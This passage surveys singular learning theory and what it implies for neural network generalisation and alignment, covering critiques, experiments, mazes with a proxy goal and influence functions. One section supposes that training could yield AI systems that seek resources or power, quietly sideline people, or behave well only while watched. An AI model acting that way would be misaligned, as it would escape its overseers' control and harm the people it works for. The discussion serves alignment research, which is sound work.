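where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the loss on each training example varies across the posterior. Someone who could show why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data would have solved it. Exact results exist only for simple cases, but they are encouraging. In a two-layer linear network of width ten, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 37.5 when the target matrix is zero, 47 when it has rank 5 and 50 when it has full rank, so simpler targets do get lower values.

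Skalse accepts that low λ almost certainly corresponds to simplicity in neural networks, but objects that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the algebraic geometry. On his account, randomly chosen weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and SGD picks roughly at random among the weights that fit the training data.

*Why AI works*, a paper from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, studies a bias of this kind in networks of logic gates. In the smallest case, two gates each read the inputs a and b, and a third gate reads their outputs. Each gate can compute any of 16 functions, which makes 4,096 combinations. Of these, 680 compute "always true" and 168 compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is true. The bias grows with depth. However, the number of combinations that compute a function depends only on how many of the four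 input pairs make it true, so "copy a" is as rare as exclusive-or, though most people would call it far simpler. A strong bias towards simple functions can therefore still fail to match what people mean by simple.

### Finite data and many parameters

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has studied LLC estimates in networks that learn modular addition, raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact as n goes to infinity with the network held fixed, but objects that large networks may never come near that limit.

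The number of parameters is one reason. The "bounded terms" in the free energy formula stay bounded as n grows, but they can be enormous in a large network. Suppose two regions have the same λ, but along a million directions the loss curves a quarter as steeply in the second region as in the first. The second region is twice as wide in each of those directions, so it has 2^1,000,000 times the volume, and its free energy is lower by about 693,000. With a million examples, outweighing this would take a difference in λ of about 50,000. Vaintrob notes that in the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

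The other reason is that a small change to the loss can remove a singularity. For example, a loss of w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding 0.001w² raises λ to 1/2, the regular value, because the squared term dominates close enough to zero. The two terms are equal when each is one millionth, so with far fewer than a million examples, the posterior still spreads out as though λ were 1/4. The theorem's value of 1/2 is correct, but it describes the posterior only at larger sample sizes. Exact symmetries of the architecture survive such changes, but Vaintrob argues that they account for only a small part of the singular-looking behaviour that researchers measure.

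He gives two cases where he believes the formula fails. In one, researchers analysed modular addition with mean-field theory, a method from physics that treats each neuron's weights as an independent draw from a common distribution. Experiments confirmed their predictions. In their analysis, an integral over that distribution takes the place of λ. The integral need not be a rational number, whereas Watanabe's λ always is, and no region around a singularity controls the free energy.

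In the other case, a linear network learns two matrices whose product should equal a target matrix. The formula works if every singular value of the target (its strength along one of a set of independent directions) is either clearly large or exactly zero. In trained networks the singular values fall gradually, and the i-th is roughly i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the 100th is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579, so no cutoff naturally separates large values from those treated as zero. Vaintrob reports that a prediction based on any cutoff gets even the growth of the free energy with n wrong, but he only sketches the calculation.

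He considers the LLC estimate a useful thermodynamic quantity, like heat capacity, whether or not a singularity explains its value, so he does not want researchers to stop measuring it. This view keeps the experiments but gives up part of premise 2, because the theorems would no longer guarantee what an estimate implies about posterior mass.

### Predicted and observed scaling

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compared LLC estimates with theory in several small models. The clearest success was a linear network that maps 100 inputs through r hidden units to 100 outputs. Matrices of rank r form a smooth surface with r(200 − r) dimensions, so λ should be half of that, or 100r − 0.5r². The curve that best fitted the estimates included the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², which match the predicted shape but have coefficients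 about 13% too low.

A polynomial with freely adjustable coefficients is a regular model, so λ should be about half its degree, but the estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. This is probably because high powers of small numbers are tiny. With inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too little for any practical sampler to detect. Above degree 499, the 500 training examples also no longer determine the coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on a short interval, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. The true λ is the regular one, and the estimates are lower because the estimator works at finite resolution, much as Vaintrob's argument predicts.

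The third model was an autoencoder, a ReLU network that compressed its input to r numbers and then reconstructed it. The estimates rose almost perfectly linearly with r, which Lakkapragada had not expected from a singular model and could not explain. But raising r by one also adds about 256 weights, so the parameter count rises linearly too, and we cannot tell from this experiment whether the estimates follow the difficulty of the task or the size of the network.

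Lakkapragada also tested whether the drop in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and their delays were weakly related to the drop in the expected direction. In 60 toy networks that form polygons, the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions. The hypothesis is based on a law from chemistry that relates the rate of a reaction to the height of an energy barrier, but the experiments measured only the difference in free energy before and after the transition. These results are therefore little evidence against λ.

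### Measuring the volume directly

One response to the problem of limits is to measure volume at a fixed tolerance instead of using the exponent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely random starting weights are to already behave like a given trained network. Weights counted as equivalent if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network's predictions stayed within 0.01 nats all along the straight line between them and the trained weights.

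Scherlis and Belrose's method picks a random direction from the trained weights, searches for the distance at which the predictions have changed too much, and combines many such distances into a volume. In most directions this distance is short, so a simple average is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already collects. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits of an ordinary stored number. This may be because trained weights lie far from typical starting values, or because the estimate is still much too low. They say they do not know how close the estimate is to the true value.

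Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one with an extra term that rewarded poor performance on a set of held-out images. Both fitted the training data, but the "poisoned" network generalised worse and ended with the smaller volume. Its volume was the larger early in training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also dropped. The difference in volume was visible even when they used only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. This supports a link between volume and generalisation, though the poisoned network also had more to learn, which alone could have shrunk its volume.

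One result seems to contradict singular learning theory. The volume scaled as the tolerance to the power N/2, where N is the number of parameters, as it would for a regular model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their measure of behaviour is less singular than the training loss, or that their bell-curve prior cuts off the flat directions. The sampling method could also be responsible. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ can vary freely between −1 and 1, the settings with loss below the tolerance ε form a strip of area 4√ε. Along a typical direction, the distance from the centre to the edge of the strip is proportional to √ε, so an area estimated from typical directions is proportional to ε. Only directions almost parallel to the strip reveal its length, and in millions of dimensions random sampling hardly ever finds them.

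### What kind of simplicity λ measures

Parameter count is a crude measure of complexity, and λ improves on it by ignoring parameters that have no effect. Flatness, measured by second derivatives, is closer to λ. Unlike λ, however, it depends on steepness and cannot distinguish a loss of w⁴ from a perfectly flat direction.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, depends only on the function, apart from a constant set by the programming language, whereas λ also depends on how a particular model represents the function. In the discussion with Skalse, Murfet described Kolmogorov complexity as the information needed to specify a program and λ as the information needed to refine parameters that are already almost right. The model a² + bx² shows that the two can rank functions differently.

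There is still reason to expect them to agree often. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* observes that a function can be simple because many programs compute it, as well as because a short one does, and *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* connects the two. Adding code that never runs can turn a 1,000-bit program into nearly 2^1000 different 2,000-bit programs that do the same thing. A short program therefore has far more equivalent versions of a given length than a long one does. Unused units in a neural network could have a similar effect, since their weights can vary without changing the network's output. Skalse's polynomial has no comparable way to leave spare parameters unused.

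Even where this reasoning applies, a shorter program does not always have a lower λ. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) considers a computer that may misread the symbols of its program, and treats the probability of each misreading as a parameter. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the output changes in proportion to the error probability h and the extra loss rises with h², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from any single misreading, the output changes only in proportion to h² and the extra loss rises with h⁴, so the symbol adds 1/4.

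For example, a program of 100 unprotected symbols, each with one possible misreading, has λ = 50. Suppose 20 more symbols make the program run the calculation three times and take a majority vote, which protects the original 100 symbols but not the new 20. The longer program has λ = 100/4 + 20/2 = 35, so with enough data the posterior gives it more probability. Murfet presents the analysis as preliminary, and nobody knows whether neural network training has a similar effect. As a possible example, he mentions backup heads, which are parts of a transformer that take over when another part fails.

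### Compressing language models

More generally, λ can be interpreted as a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves a theorem about a sender who transmits a model and then the data encoded with it. If the model can represent the true distribution, some code has an excess length equal to the complexity terms of the free energy formula, up to a bounded amount. This code gives shorter descriptions to distributions that occupy more of parameter space. λ is therefore a description length in a language that the architecture defines, so it need not match the length of a computer program.

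Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau and colleagues, who proved the theorem, also give a less formal argument about rounding a network's weights. On a grid with spacing h in d dimensions, each cell has a volume of about h^d. For a cell to fit inside a low-loss region of volume ε^λ, h can be at most about ε^(λ/d), so each weight needs about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits. With a tolerance ε of 0.01, a regular model needs 3.3 bits per weight, and a model with a fifth of the regular λ needs 0.7. The argument compares only volumes, but a long, thin region can have enough volume and still be too narrow for the cell.

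Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. For each network they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, and a linear fit accounted for at least 98% of the variation. They regard this as an independent check on LLC estimates at a scale where nobody knows the true values.

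The check is useful but weaker than it looks from the 98%. If the argument is right, the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, should follow a straight line, but the fits use the number of levels itself and leave out some stages of training. In most of these models the LLC estimate rises steadily during training, so anything else that rises steadily would correlate with it. Plotting the levels against training steps gives similar curves.

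Other forms of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, networks with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in the training of the largest model. Networks with higher LLCs also tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight, but there was no clear pattern with noise of a fixed size. The curves for removing attention heads were too jagged to compare with the LLC.

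The estimates came from short runs of 100 or 200 sampling steps, with nβ set to 30. By the estimator's definition, an LLC estimate of 15 then corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.5, which is far from the limit of vanishing tolerance in which λ is defined. The experiments therefore support Vaintrob's reading at least as well as Watanabe's. In Vaintrob's reading, the estimate reflects how precisely a network's weights must be set, at a tolerance that the researcher chooses.

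### From test error to unfamiliar inputs

Compressibility and the λ/n theorem both concern performance on data from one distribution. Skalse's polynomial example shows that this performance can imply little about other inputs. If every training example has x = 1, all five of his functions make perfect predictions, and λ is 1/2 for each. At x = 2, they predict 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The posterior still gives the five functions different weights, but the differences come from the prior and the parameter-function map, not from λ.

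*From SLT to AIT*, a post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, attributes this limitation to the assumption that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. It uses algorithmic information theory, which studies program length, to derive an upper bound on the error of Bayesian learning that also holds for inputs from a new distribution. But that bound, like the λ/n theorem, applies to the averaged prediction, and a developer releases a single network, which may be the one that answers 16.

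## Why the most probable solution may not be the intended one

Developers might not want the most probable solution, even if training always found it and they could predict what it would be. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that because the posterior gives simple solutions more probability, training can arrive at a rough approximation of what the data specify, and that this approximation may be dangerous. Their argument is the most detailed case for premise 3, that the region in which a network ends up bears on whether it is safe.

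### From training data to a misaligned system

Developers align language models mainly by changing the effective training data, even when they have a model judge answers against written principles. They therefore control what the network computes only indirectly.

The data leave several solutions open, and these can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The posterior probability of each solution depends partly on its local learning coefficient (LLC), and when there are few enough examples, a simpler solution can be more probable than a more accurate one.

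Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues then imagine a specification of good behaviour that consists of a constitution and thousands of pages of detail. They assume that only the intended behaviour has the lowest loss on the resulting data. A network that follows most of the rules but replaces the difficult exceptions with a shortcut would have a slightly higher loss, but it might be much simpler, and the posterior could then favour it. The system would be misaligned despite a flawless objective, although people often attribute misalignment to a badly chosen one.

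The shortcut may be harmful. For instance, acquiring resources helps with many goals, so examples of it may be common in the data, and a network may learn it as a general habit. A very capable system could also learn that people make worse decisions than it does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that such a system might sideline people without ever openly contradicting them.

Some steps are better supported than others. The first describes current practice, and the coin game is an example of the second. The trade-off between loss and complexity is proven for the posterior, under the conditions given earlier, but only conjectured for SGD. It is an assumption that the shortcut is simpler than the intended solution.

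### When both solutions fit equally well

In the coin game, "move right" and "go to the coin" fitted the training levels equally well. If the unintended solution in such a pair has the lower LLC, adding more data of the same kind increases the odds in its favour.

The LLCs could also be equal, as they were for Skalse's five functions when every example had x = 1. In that case, more data of the same kind would not change which solution is most probable.

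In either case, developers need examples on which the two solutions disagree, such as levels with the coin in a different place. They can produce these only if they have some idea of what the network might have learned instead.

### When the intended solution fits slightly better

If the intended solution has a lower loss, enough data will make it the more probable one, and large language models may seem to train on enough. Suppose there are 10¹² examples and the intended solution's LLC is higher by a million. The logarithm of 10¹² is 27.6, so the simpler solution starts with an advantage of 27.6 million in the log-odds, or 0.0000276 per example. It therefore remains more probable only if its average loss is less than about 0.00003 higher, which corresponds to giving the correct outputs about 0.003% less probability.

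A shortcut that did slightly worse on most inputs would almost certainly exceed this limit, but one that matched the intended solution except in rare situations might not. Suppose each failure adds 5 to the loss on that example, so the shortcut gives the correct output about 1/150 of the probability that the intended solution does. The table shows how many such examples the data must contain before the intended solution becomes more probable.

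| LLC gap | Largest average loss gap the simpler solution survives | Distinguishing examples needed | Share of 10¹² examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | 5,500 | 1 in 181 million |
| 1 million | 0.00003 | 5.5 million | 1 in 181,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.03 | 5.5 billion | 1 in 181 |

Whether the intended solution is the most probable one depends almost entirely on the number of distinguishing examples, not their share of the data. If developers collected ten times as much data without adding any distinguishing examples, the number needed in the middle row would rise from 5.5 million to 6 million, because log n would be slightly larger. A huge dataset therefore gives little protection against a shortcut that fails only in situations the dataset hardly covers. Situations in which an AI system could do serious harm may well be among these, because they are rare in ordinary life.

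The gap of a million is an illustrative guess, since the true LLC of a large transformer is unknown, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* notes. The formula also assumes independent examples, which neighbouring words in a text are not. But if each example were a document of a thousand words, n would be 10⁹ and the simpler solution's advantage would fall only from 27.6 million to 20.7 million. The constant terms are a bigger problem. Forty million directions are a small fraction of those in a network with a trillion parameters, yet if the intended solution's region were twice as wide in that many directions, that alone would cancel the simpler solution's advantage.

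Alignment training typically uses far fewer examples than the initial training on text. With 100,000 examples and an LLC gap of 1,000, a simpler solution could have an average loss up to 0.115 higher and still be more probable. However, fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode what the model learned in its initial training, and a Bayesian would represent this with a prior concentrated near those weights. Such a prior could favour either solution by more than the LLC gap does.

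Developers often compress a trained network so that it can run on a phone or a robot. They remove weights or store them less precisely, and accept a small loss of accuracy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also suggest that if the accuracy is lost mainly in rare situations, compression could turn an aligned network into one that follows the shortcut.

### Rare cases in mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how rare situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy goal have to be before training goes wrong. In its main example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The proxy goal, "go to the corner", therefore usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal of reaching the cheese. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy (a rule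 for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal.

They prove that training can produce a proxy-seeking policy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, then some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly after release, because failing on every distinguishing level lowers the average reward by at most ε.

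The theorem shows that such a policy is possible but doesn't estimate how likely training is to find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the model. The posterior's bias toward simplicity is one possible explanation for why training would produce the proxy-seeking policy rather than one of the many others within the same margin.

Their experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, where the unintended behaviour was to collect more keys than needed. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to teach the mouse to follow the cheese. An earlier group had found that 2% was enough in a version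 of the coin game.

These shares are far larger than those in the table, so training can miss the intended goal even when situations that distinguish it from other goals are fairly common. The experiments do not show that simplicity is the cause, because slow training could also keep a policy from improving. Training for much longer did make the mouse in the dish task slightly more robust.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which an adversary repeatedly selects the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary shows it more levels with the cheese away from the corner, so a failure that was rare in training becomes common. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of optimal on every distribution over the available levels.

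In practice, the adversary has to estimate the shortfall and find the levels. The strongest version was given each level's best possible reward and was robust at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. A version that estimated the best reward from past attempts did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. When training contained no distinguishing levels, an adversary could prevent the failure only if it could create them by editing existing levels. The method also requires a reward that is correct in the rare situations, which developers of language models may not have.

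### Is the intended solution more complex?

So far, we have assumed that the shortcut is the simpler solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this by observing that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, most of which a heuristic can leave out and still work most of the time. *Patterning* similarly suggests that a single power-seeking habit of acquiring resources or control may be easier to represent than a separate best policy for each environment, so the posterior could favour the habit even if it earns less reward.

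These conjectures are plausible, but a rule that takes many pages to describe can still have a low LLC, because the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model. To show that the intended behaviour is more complex in this sense, researchers would have to compare the LLCs, measured on the same data, of networks that have learned each behaviour.

Only the difference in LLC between the two networks matters, and they may share most of their complexity. A language model needs grammar, facts and a good deal of knowledge about what people approve of just to predict text. If it already represents what the user wants, acting on that might add little complexity. Some misaligned behaviour would need extra machinery. For example, a system that behaved well only while people were watching would have to detect when they were watching, as well as represent what they wanted to see.

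Simplicity can also favour the solution a developer wants. In the linear regression experiments by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, the general method was the simpler solution, but memorisation replaced it as training continued. A developer who wanted the general method would have done better to stop training before that happened.

For a language model that imitates text, developers can also reasonably guess that a simple function that fits the data well will mostly continue a text as people would, because it has to reproduce the data. This is some reason to expect familiar behaviour, and it counters the argument that a safe outcome is unlikely merely because so many functions fit the data. It is less reassuring when AI systems generate most of the training data, faster than people can read it.

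Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also note that a little further fine-tuning can undo safety training, and they infer that current methods create shallow structures in the network. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that bad behaviour is similarly fragile. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an acceptable answer, and derive how the score changes during fine-tuning. One term in their equation opposes the model's current tendency, which makes both strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models easier to reverse.

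The experiments covered safety training, misbehaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning, and the positive or negative tone of a model's answers. In each setting, later fine-tuning reversed the earlier behaviour, and the model then relearned that behaviour faster than it had the first time. The theory also predicts a stronger reversal when the earlier fine-tuning used less varied data, and controlled safety experiments were consistent with this. The ease of removing safety training is therefore only weak evidence that aligned solutions in particular are complex or improbable.

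### Regret in place of loss

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues measure the complexity of an intended and an unintended policy in a small reinforcement learning task. To interpret the measurements, they first had to extend Watanabe's theory, because an agent that learns by trial and reward has no correct outputs to predict.

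In place of loss they use regret, the current policy's average shortfall from the best achievable reward, and they borrow an idea from control theory that treats the probability of an outcome as proportional to exp(−cost). With regret as the cost, this gives a generalised posterior:

posterior density at w ∝ exp(−n × estimated regret at w) × prior density at w

Here n is the number of episodes, or complete attempts at the task. Estimating the regret is harder than estimating a loss. The same labelled example can test any classifier, but an episode shows only what happened under the policy that produced it. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance weights:

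estimated regret at w = average over episodes of (weight × shortfall in that episode)

The shortfall is the difference between the best possible reward from the episode's starting point and the reward the agent got. The weight is the probability of the episode under the policy at w, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the weight depends only on the agent's choices. Suppose an old policy produced an episode by moving left three times, with probability 0.5 each time, and the policy at w would move left with probability 0.9 each time. The episode is more likely under the policy at w, so it gets a weight of 1.8³, or about 5.8.

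The weights make the estimate correct on average, but it can be very noisy. If the same ratio of 1.8 held for 64 steps, a single episode would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁶. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it does not guarantee that the estimate is usable at a realistic number of episodes.

The theorem states that, near a suitable solution, the posterior mass of a region U behaves like

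exp(−n × estimated regret at the solution) × n^(−λ) × (log n)^(m−1)

where λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the regret. This is Watanabe's formula with regret in place of loss, so the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity applies.

The key assumption is that no possible episode has a negative shortfall, but a lucky episode can violate it. Suppose the best policy is a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is 0.6, so every win has a shortfall of −0.4. Even an optimal policy's total shortfall over n episodes then fluctuates by order √n, which for large n is much greater than the λ log n term that measures complexity.

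The assumption holds if actions have fixed results and the model contains an optimal policy, even when the starting point is random. Writing one answer to a prompt meets the first condition, since each word is just added to the text, but a conversation does not, because the user's replies are unpredictable. Many networks also fall slightly short of the second condition, because they always give every action some positive probability. They can approach a policy that never makes a bad move but cannot equal it.

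### A mouse that learns the corner first

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of the cheese task, which used an open 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and it earns less the longer it takes to reach the cheese. In the run they show in detail, the cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. They describe the corner episodes as about a third of the total, but the setting they report implies 40%. There are only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly at any point in training.

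After a short random phase, the network went through three policies. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly level under each policy and dropped quickly between policies, while the estimated LLC rose. Over 25 networks, the estimates averaged 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third.

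In this task, the intended policy was the more complex one by the theory's measure. If training had stopped after 2,000 steps, it would have produced a competent mouse with the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues argue that an early policy may use a different algorithm from the final one, and may persist because it is simpler. They contrast this with the common view that an early policy is an unfinished version of the final one, which more training will refine.

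The proportions of the two kinds of level correspond to the two cases above. When the cheese was always in the corner, nothing in training pushed the network to learn anything else, and more training would not have helped. When some episodes had the cheese elsewhere, the network eventually learned the intended goal. When the cheese could be anywhere in every episode, the phases that favoured the corner did not appear. Even with mixed levels, under some settings that penalised delay less, the network skipped the second phase and went directly from the first policy to the third.

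The LLC estimates call for some caution. A phase that training later leaves may not be a local minimum, in which case its estimate could be too low and would exaggerate the difference between the early phases and the last. The estimates also varied considerably between networks, with standard deviations of 47 in the second phase and 85 in the third. They gradually fell within the third phase while the policy hardly changed, so part of the LLC reflects how the network implements a policy rather than which policy it implements.

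The phases occur in the order the theory predicts, but not at the predicted time. An ideal version of the corner-seeking policy misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes under the reported settings, which lowers its average reward by about 0.37. With an LLC gap of about 203, the two main terms of the formula imply that the posterior should switch to the cheese-seeking policy at about 4,600 episodes. Each training step used 9,600 episodes, and after 2,000 steps, or 19 million episodes, the mouse was still heading for the corner.

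Rewards, unlike losses based on probabilities, have no natural scale, so changing their units could remove this discrepancy. Dividing every reward by 2,000 would move the predicted switch to about 18 million episodes without changing the ranking of policies or their LLCs. The theory therefore cannot predict when the switch will happen unless researchers can fix the scale independently. Under the natural assumption that the cheese is worth a reward of 1, the mouse pursued the corner for so long because SGD was slow to leave that policy, even though the posterior no longer favoured it. A developer could not have counted on getting the intended policy just by having far more data than the formula requires.

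The experiment also does not show whether anything similar happens with human values. The intended goal was one sentence long, the reward was always correct, and the unintended policy disappeared with more training. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off may affect the reward models that developers train on human preferences and then use to train language models. Such models can learn that people prefer longer answers, or answers with lists, instead of learning what makes an answer good. These are real shortcuts, but showing that the posterior favours them because of their lower complexity would require measuring loss and LLC separately.

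A developer would also need to detect a shortcut before it causes harm. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported that the LLC estimate rose at the transitions even when the researchers computed it only on states where the policies had the same regret. If this holds more widely, the estimate could show that a network's algorithm has changed even when its score has not, but it would not identify the new algorithm. Elliott and colleagues knew that the mouse was heading for the corner because they could draw its preferred move in every cell of the grid, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

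## What the posterior reveals about a network's internal structure

The local learning coefficient (LLC) reduces the posterior around a solution to one number, which is not enough to identify the algorithm a network has learned. The posterior contains much more detail, such as which weights can vary freely and which can vary only if others compensate. Structural Bayesianism is the hypothesis that this detail reflects the algorithm the network runs. If it is correct, researchers could study how a network works by sampling parameters around its trained weights.

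### Programs that a computer can misread

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) develop the hypothesis for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols one square at a time. At each step, it follows a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move, based on its current state and the symbol it reads. This table is the machine's program. A universal Turing machine can run any such program by reading the table from a second tape.

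As in Murfet's *Simple versus Short*, the universal machine may misread the table, and the parameters are the probabilities of the possible misreadings. An ordinary program is a point where these probabilities are all zero. The data are input strings with their correct yes-or-no answers, so every noisy program has a loss, and a program that always answers correctly has a local learning coefficient (LLC).

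Murfet and Troiani prove that the shape of the loss around a correct program depends on which misreadings lead to wrong answers. The machine may consult a table entry several times in one run, so let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of type i can spoil the answer to input x. For small misreading probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, the extra loss is, up to constant factors and higher-order terms,

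average over inputs x of (g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + …)²

The higher-order terms count combinations of several misreadings.

Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with a separate routine. A misreading in one routine cannot affect inputs that the other handles. For two misreadings from different routines, g₁(x)g₂(x) is therefore zero for every x, and the expanded formula has no w₁w₂ term. If both misreadings affect the same inputs, the term is present. The curvature of the loss therefore reflects the division into routines.

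Error correction also affects the loss. If a program still answers correctly after any C misreadings out of d possible kinds, its LLC is at most d/(2(C + 1)). With C = 1 the bound is d/4, as in Murfet's majority-vote example. The bound assumes that no other misreadings can occur, which is restrictive because no later step can correct an error in writing the final answer.

Murfet and Troiani analyze a program with a six-row table that accepts strings containing the letter A. They run it for two steps on strings of one or two letters and check all 30 possible misreadings. Twenty-four of them never change an answer on their own, and the other six produce curvature in only four independent directions. One of these directions corresponds to misreading the instruction to stay in the accepting state after reading an A. This misreading makes the program reject A, AB and AA.

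### What remains a conjecture

For neural networks, structural Bayesianism is still a conjecture. Even for Turing machines, the result depends on how errors enter the computation. Murfet and Troiani imagine a universal machine that recognises part of a program, skips it and looks up the answer in a built-in list. The structure of the skipped part then has no effect on the loss. They also expect most ways of making programs continuous to give no precise relation between the loss and a program's structure.

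In their setting, each parameter is the probability of one specific error in running the program. A weight in a neural network may contribute to many computations at once, so a small change to it need not correspond to a change in any one step of an algorithm.

The theorem also derives properties of the loss from the program, but does not show that anyone could infer the program from the loss. Different programs can look alike in part. For example, Murfet and Troiani compare two programs for the letter-A task on a single misreading and find the same curvature for both. They acknowledge that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to test the hypothesis against, so their evidence consists of examples. Neural networks allow a more practical test, because researchers have used other methods to identify what some of their parts do.

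### Susceptibilities

Physicists study a material by applying a small disturbance and measuring its response. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, do the same with a network by slightly changing the data. Suppose a fraction h of the data now comes from another source, such as computer code. If L is the loss on the original data and L′ the loss on the new source, the loss at each parameter setting changes by hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights. Its susceptibility is

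χ = (1/nβ) × rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as h rises from zero

Measuring this directly would mean sampling a new posterior for every change in the data. Fortunately, samples from the original posterior are enough. The change in the data multiplies the posterior density at each setting by exp(−nβhΔL), apart from a constant that keeps the total probability at one. For small h this factor is about 1 − nβhΔL, so settings where ΔL is above average lose probability to those where it is below average. If φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, the average of φ falls. Working this out to first order gives

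χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where the covariance is the average of the product φ × ΔL minus the product of the two averages. Researchers can estimate it from SGLD samples, subject to the problems with that method described earlier.

For example, suppose the posterior consists of four equally probable settings and nβ is 100.

| Setting | φ | ΔL | Factor when h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.04 | 0.961 |
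| B | 2 | 0.03 | 0.970 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The average of φ is 2.5, the average of ΔL is 0.02 and the average of their product is 0.0325. The covariance is 0.0325 − 0.05 = −0.0175, so χ is 0.0175. Replacing 1% of the data should therefore raise the average of φ by 100 × 0.01 × 0.0175 = 0.0175, to 2.5175. Reweighting the four settings by the factors in the last column gives the same answer to four decimal places.

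The prediction fails for large changes. If the new source replaced all the data, the formula would give an average of 4.25, even though φ never exceeds 4. The true average would be 3.64.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the same reasoning to measure how one training example affects a network's performance on another example. They multiply the training example's loss by a weight, normally 1, and define the example's influence on φ as the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with that weight. This gives

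influence of example i on φ = −Cov(loss on example i, φ)

Here φ is usually the loss on a test example. If the φ column in the table were that loss and the ΔL column were the loss on a training example, the influence would be 0.0175, so counting the training example twice would raise the average test loss by about that much.

Influence functions of this kind relate data to other data, whereas Baker and colleagues use susceptibilities to relate data to parts of the network. Elliott and Murfet explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (2026) that the two are the same covariance with different choices of φ.

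The classical influence function, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, requires the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix. That inverse doesn't exist for a singular model, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues compared EK-FAC with Bayesian influence functions by retraining an image classifier with about 2 million parameters on many random subsets of its data and checking how well each method predicted the losses on test images. The two did about equally well. When they fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter language model, the Bayesian method did worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

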